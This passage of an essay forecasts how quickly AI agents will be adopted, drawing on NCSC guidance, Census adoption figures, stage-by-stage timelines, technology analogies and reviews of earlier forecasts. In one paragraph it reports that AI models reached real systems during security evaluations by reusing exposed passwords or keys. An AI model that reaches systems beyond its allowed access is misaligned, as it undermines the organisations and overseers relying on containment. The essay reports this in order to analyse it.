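Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, has published a test for judging the risk of automating a defensive action. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) lists its criteria as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The test was written for computer security but fits the table well. Disconnecting part of the grid affects thousands of homes at once, whereas a bad summary of a regulation reaches a few people, who can correct it. The NCSC recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts.

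The agency also has a much more ambitious programme, Cyber Shield, which is meant to use agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical national infrastructure. This would put agents in control of live systems. Computer Weekly describes a design in which "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents defend against them, possibly without human intervention. The programme is still a blueprint, and Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy.

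Office work is sometimes less separate from operations than the table suggests. For example, an agent that leaves out an allergy when summarising a patient's file can contribute to a medical error if a doctor relies on the summary, even though the agent prescribes nothing.

Agents can also gain access to more systems than intended. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. These were tests of hacking ability, so an ordinary office agent would have much less reason to try anything similar. But they show that a hospital can confine an agent to the billing department only if it has properly protected its other systems.

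### Attackers need no approval

A criminal who uses an agent to break into a power company doesn't need a regulator's permission, and won't pay for the damage unless someone catches him. He can also put up with a very unreliable agent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 works is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

An attacker can use an agent that fails 99% of the time by trying repeatedly, as long as attempts are inexpensive and nobody notices them. A defender needs a much more reliable agent, because even a 1% chance of error at each of 50 steps ruins about two tasks in five.

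Chismon makes a similar argument in the NCSC blog post *One does not simply defend agentically*, which starts from a security researcher's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems political. An attacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, and automated tools do well with such clear signals, but a defender often can't tell whether an action has helped. Defenders also act on the systems they protect, so a faulty update could cut off the staff's remote access and cause the disruption they wanted to prevent. For both reasons, a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

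Agents have also spread quickly among attackers. When Chismon wrote in September 2026, software makers had been releasing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

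The agency does not give a count of attacks, and current AI-assisted attacks are easy to detect, so organisations may notice and report them more often than other kinds. Still, that difference in reporting would have to be large to explain a marked rise in about two months. No hospital or power company could have approved, tested and installed an agent for its own operations in that time.

Attackers may therefore bring agents into critical domains before the organisations there choose to use any. The NCSC warned in a news release, *Cyber chief*, that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. According to *Newsweek*, the FBI said on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

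This could speed up or slow adoption. A power company that sees attackers find weaknesses in minutes may decide that its human analysts are too slow and give an agent more control than it otherwise would. Or it may connect fewer systems to one another, which would make agents less useful in the rest of its work. Chismon doesn't think organisations can rely on agents for defence yet, and advises them to keep improving their security in the traditional way while researchers work on the problem.

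## Turning the evidence into dates

The simplest way to put a date on the spread of AI is to fit an S-curve to the figures so far and extend it. About 18% of American firms used AI in December 2025. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest Census figure as 25.0%. The two figures are close enough to a year apart to treat the gap as exactly one year.

### Two curves through the same points

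The logistic curve from the first section has three unknowns: the ceiling K, the speed r and the midpoint. Two data points can determine only two of them, so the forecaster has to choose the ceiling. If s₀ is the share in the first year and s₁ the share a year later, the speed is then

r = ln[s₁ / (K − s₁)] − ln[s₀ / (K − s₀)]

With a ceiling of 100%, r is 0.42 a year, and use climbs from 25% to 80% in about six more years. With a ceiling of 50%, r is 0.58 a year, and use climbs from 25% to 45% in just under four years.

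| December | Firms using AI, ceiling 100% | Firms using AI, ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 18% |
| 2026 | 25% | 25% |
| 2027 | 34% | 32% |
| 2028 | 43% | 38% |
| 2030 | 64% | 45% |
| 2032 | 80% | 48% |

Both curves fit the data perfectly, so we can't tell from the data which ceiling is right. The curves will still be less than two points apart at the end of 2027, a gap that may be hard to see given that two consecutive Census results this autumn differed by 0.8 points. The gap should be easier to see by the end of 2028, when it exceeds five points.

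Small changes in the inputs also shift the dates. If the curve starts from the 17.3% that the Census Bureau recorded in mid-November 2025, use reaches 80% most of a year sooner.

Firms' own plans don't settle the question either. In the Census survey, 28.2% of businesses now say they expect to be using AI in the next six months, including those already using it. For six months from now, the first curve gives 29.1% and the second 28.6%. Firms' past predictions have been fairly accurate. About 9% planned to use AI at the start of 2025, and Allen found that actual use matched their plans by the end of June. But actual use is now 2.3 points higher than firms predicted six months ago.

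The ceiling depends mostly on very small firms, because about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. If every larger firm used AI and none of these small ones did, the Census would report 43% adoption. Lichtenberg reports that growth has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees, which could be an early sign of a low ceiling. But more than 60% of computing and publishing firms already use AI, so if the national ceiling is 50%, ceilings must differ widely between industries.

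The Census question counts firms that use chatbots as well as those that use agents, so the two curves give at most an upper limit on the share of firms that will delegate work to agents. They don't show how much of those firms' work agents will do.

### Adding up the stages

Agents aren't yet in use in much of medicine, power and defence, so forecasters there have no adoption data to fit a curve to. They can instead estimate how long each remaining stage will take. A model has to become capable enough, someone has to build a product around it, regulators have to approve the product, a first organisation has to start using it, and others have to follow.

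Suppose we want to know when half of American hospitals will let an agent change drug doses without a doctor confirming each change. The lengths in this table are guesses, chosen to show how the method works.

| Stage | Years | Can it overlap with other stages? | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient capability (C) | 1–5 | Yes, with building the product | Yes, if AI speeds up AI research |
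| Product that works with hospital records (P) | 1–3 | Yes, with improving the model | Yes, because much of the work is software |
| Trials, approval and rules on liability (A) | 2–6 | Only a little, because the trials need a nearly finished product | The paperwork, but not the time needed to follow patients |
| First deployment (D) | 1–2 | Hardly, because it needs approval | A little |
| Spread to half of hospitals (S) | 6–15 | Hardly, because most hospitals wait for results elsewhere | Partly, by making set-up and staff training easier |

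If each stage had to wait for the one before, the total would be 11 to 31 years. But developers can build the product while the model improves, so only the longer of those two stages counts:

total = max(C, P) + A + D + S

This gives 10 to 28 years, or a date between the end of 2036 and the end of 2054. The extremes require every stage to go well or every stage to go badly. If the stages were independent and every length within each range were equally likely, about nine outcomes in ten would fall between 14 and 24 years. The stages are probably not independent, since a bad accident could delay both approval and spread, so the range that covers nine outcomes in ten is probably wider.

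The calculation is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. If AI halved the time needed for both capability and the product, it would bring the date forward by six months to two and a half years. If it halved the time needed for spread, it would bring the date forward by three to seven and a half years. The date therefore depends less on how soon models will be good enough than on whether agents can make themselves easier for hospitals to adopt.

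Driverless taxis offer a rough check. Waymo took 11 years from the start of the project to a public service, which is within the table's range of 4 to 13 years for everything before spread. Spread has been slow to start. In the last quarter of 2024, four years after Waymo opened to the public, driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In the institute's monthly survey of forecasters, the median expert expected 20% by the end of 2030, the median member of the public 12%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments) 8%. Even the experts' figure would require the share to double every year, and it would still be far below half after ten years of public service.

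Six years therefore looks optimistic for the hospital agent's spread, although a hospital would be installing software, while Waymo has to supply a car for every ride. Public attention is a poor guide to adoption. In a Los Angeles survey, the USC Schaeffer Center found that 5% of residents had used a driverless taxi in the past year, compared with 28% who had used a ride-hailing service with a driver.

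Adding up stages leaves out anything the forecaster didn't think of. For example, a list drawn up in 2020 for driverless taxis might well have left out a ban from California's freeways six years after the service opened.

### Which earlier technology to compare agents with

A third method is to find a similar technology and assume agents will take as long to spread. The answer depends almost entirely on which technology the forecaster picks.

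| Comparison | What happened | Date for agents, counting from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in factories | Productivity surged about 40 years after the first power stations opened | Mid-2060s |
| Personal computers | Productivity growth picked up about 18 years after small computers went on sale to the public | About 2043 |
| Smartphones | More than half of American adults had one six years after the first iPhone | About 2031 |
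| Hired workers | Firms take on capable people within weeks or months | Months after agents can do whole jobs |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first two show when productivity was affected and the third shows when people owned the technology. People compare them anyway, and someone who likens agents to smartphones may expect changes by 2031 that someone who likens them to electricity doesn't expect until the 2060s.

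People also choose a comparison to show how important they think AI is, but its importance doesn't determine how fast it will spread. In Farnam Street's *Why AI Isn't What You Think*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans calls AI the biggest thing since the iPhone, but "only" that. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AI's impact by 2040 to be comparable in size to that of electricity or the car.

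A better approach would be to match technologies by what slowed their adoption. An agent that sorts one person's email needs little more than a phone app does, so smartphones are a reasonable guide. An agent that settles insurance claims requires the insurer to change its procedures, as the move from mainframes to client/server computing did. For the hospital agent, driverless cars are probably a closer match than any of the four comparisons in the table. Patel's comparison with hired workers applies only once an agent can do a whole job and someone has settled who is responsible for its mistakes. No single comparison can date the spread of agents in general, because different uses face different obstacles.

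### How recent forecasts have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares a range of AI forecasts with what happened over 18 months. He uses figures from his own March 2025 article, questions he answered as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined that August, and some well-known forecasts by others. He is open about his own mistakes, but the forecasts cover questions he chose or happened to answer, so they are not a random sample.

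Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. The errors also differed by subject.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
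| Capability: length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Capability: solving a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, asked in December 2024) | 2026 |
| Revenue: OpenAI and Anthropic combined, annualised | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
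| Use: share of American work assisted by AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Economy: large effects on GDP or employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

Forecasters made their largest errors about capability. Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected, though not faster than everyone expected. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue was $225 billion by the end of 2026, which he thinks may be too high. Most forecasters were right about the wider economy.

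A forecast can also overestimate how fast capabilities will improve while underestimating revenue. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI improves extremely quickly, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month. Yet Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

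Other reviews only partly support Todd's ranking of the forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy*, superforecasters and experts did equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, though both groups underestimated AI progress. Those questions also covered subjects such as climate change, so the two groups may not be equally accurate on AI alone.

Forecasters can look too optimistic on a different set of questions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and by August only one of the five it had settled had come true. That prediction was about capability, namely that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four that failed were about use: that agents would join the workforce in 2025, that AI would soon write 90% of code,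 and that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The site is unsigned and five cases are very few, but driverless cars fit the same pattern. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous vehicles timeline and roadmap ahead* says early forecasts expected mass adoption in the 2020s, and it now projects a more gradual path.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, attributes the difference to the fact that forecasters could predict capability well by extending steady trends, which politics, culture and the economy don't follow. Nardo's main evidence is a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, which correctly predicted chatbots and then agents but wrongly predicted that the internet would split along ideological lines. The division isn't perfectly clean, since the successes Nardo describes as mostly technical include the prediction that 2026 would be the age of the AI assistant, which is partly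 about use.

### Forecasts of adoption

The best forecasts of adoption itself come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts, which began in June 2025. The experts forecast what share of American work hours generative AI will assist. Their median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, while the public's median forecast for 2030 was 10%.

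The first of these forecasts was too low. Surveys had already put the share at about 4.1% in November 2024, so the median expert had in effect predicted no growth, which is a poor result for a question about the near future.

The 2030 forecast looks reasonable so far. By the second quarter of 2026, the share had reached 6.3%. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate as since late 2024, it will reach about 20% by mid-2030, or about 12% if it instead keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year. The experts' forecast of 18% lies between the two, and their forecast of 8% for 2027 is close to both projections.

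Bettors on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were much less certain. They put a 15% chance on a figure below 10% of work hours in 2030 and a 20% chance on one outside the listed ranges, which stop at 50%. Few people had bet on the question, so these odds deserve little weight. The measure also leaves out most of the work that agents do alone.

The experts on the panel disagree widely about how fast change will come, but their profession doesn't explain why. Economists didn't predict slower change than people in the AI industry. The institute compared every pair of expert groups on each suitable question, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance would produce.

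### What to watch

Some popular indicators are too erratic to be very useful. Lichtenberg reports that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. AI use can't have fallen 97% in five months, so these figures must depend heavily on a few large announcements and on what companies choose to blame.

The share of firms using AI is steadier, but it does little to show which side is right, because Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that most firms will soon use AI for something. The indicators below track how much work agents do and how quickly organisations change. None would be decisive alone. Flat productivity, for example, would fit both slow diffusion and the early part of a J-curve.

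| Indicator | Slow-diffusion view | Fast-diffusion view |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work that agents do and people accept, outside software, in 2030 | A few per cent in most firms | A large share in many industries |
| Time before firms new to agents give a much better model regular work | A year or more | Weeks or a few months |
| Time that firms starting in 2028 need to reach the level of today's heavy users | About as long as the early starters needed | Much less, because agents do most of the set-up |
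| Output per hour by 2030 in the industries that use agents most | Little different from other industries | Clearly growing faster |
| Driverless share of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2030 | 8% or less | 20% or more |
| Hospital agents that change doses without a doctor's confirmation, at the end of 2030 | Still in trials | Approved and working in several hospitals |
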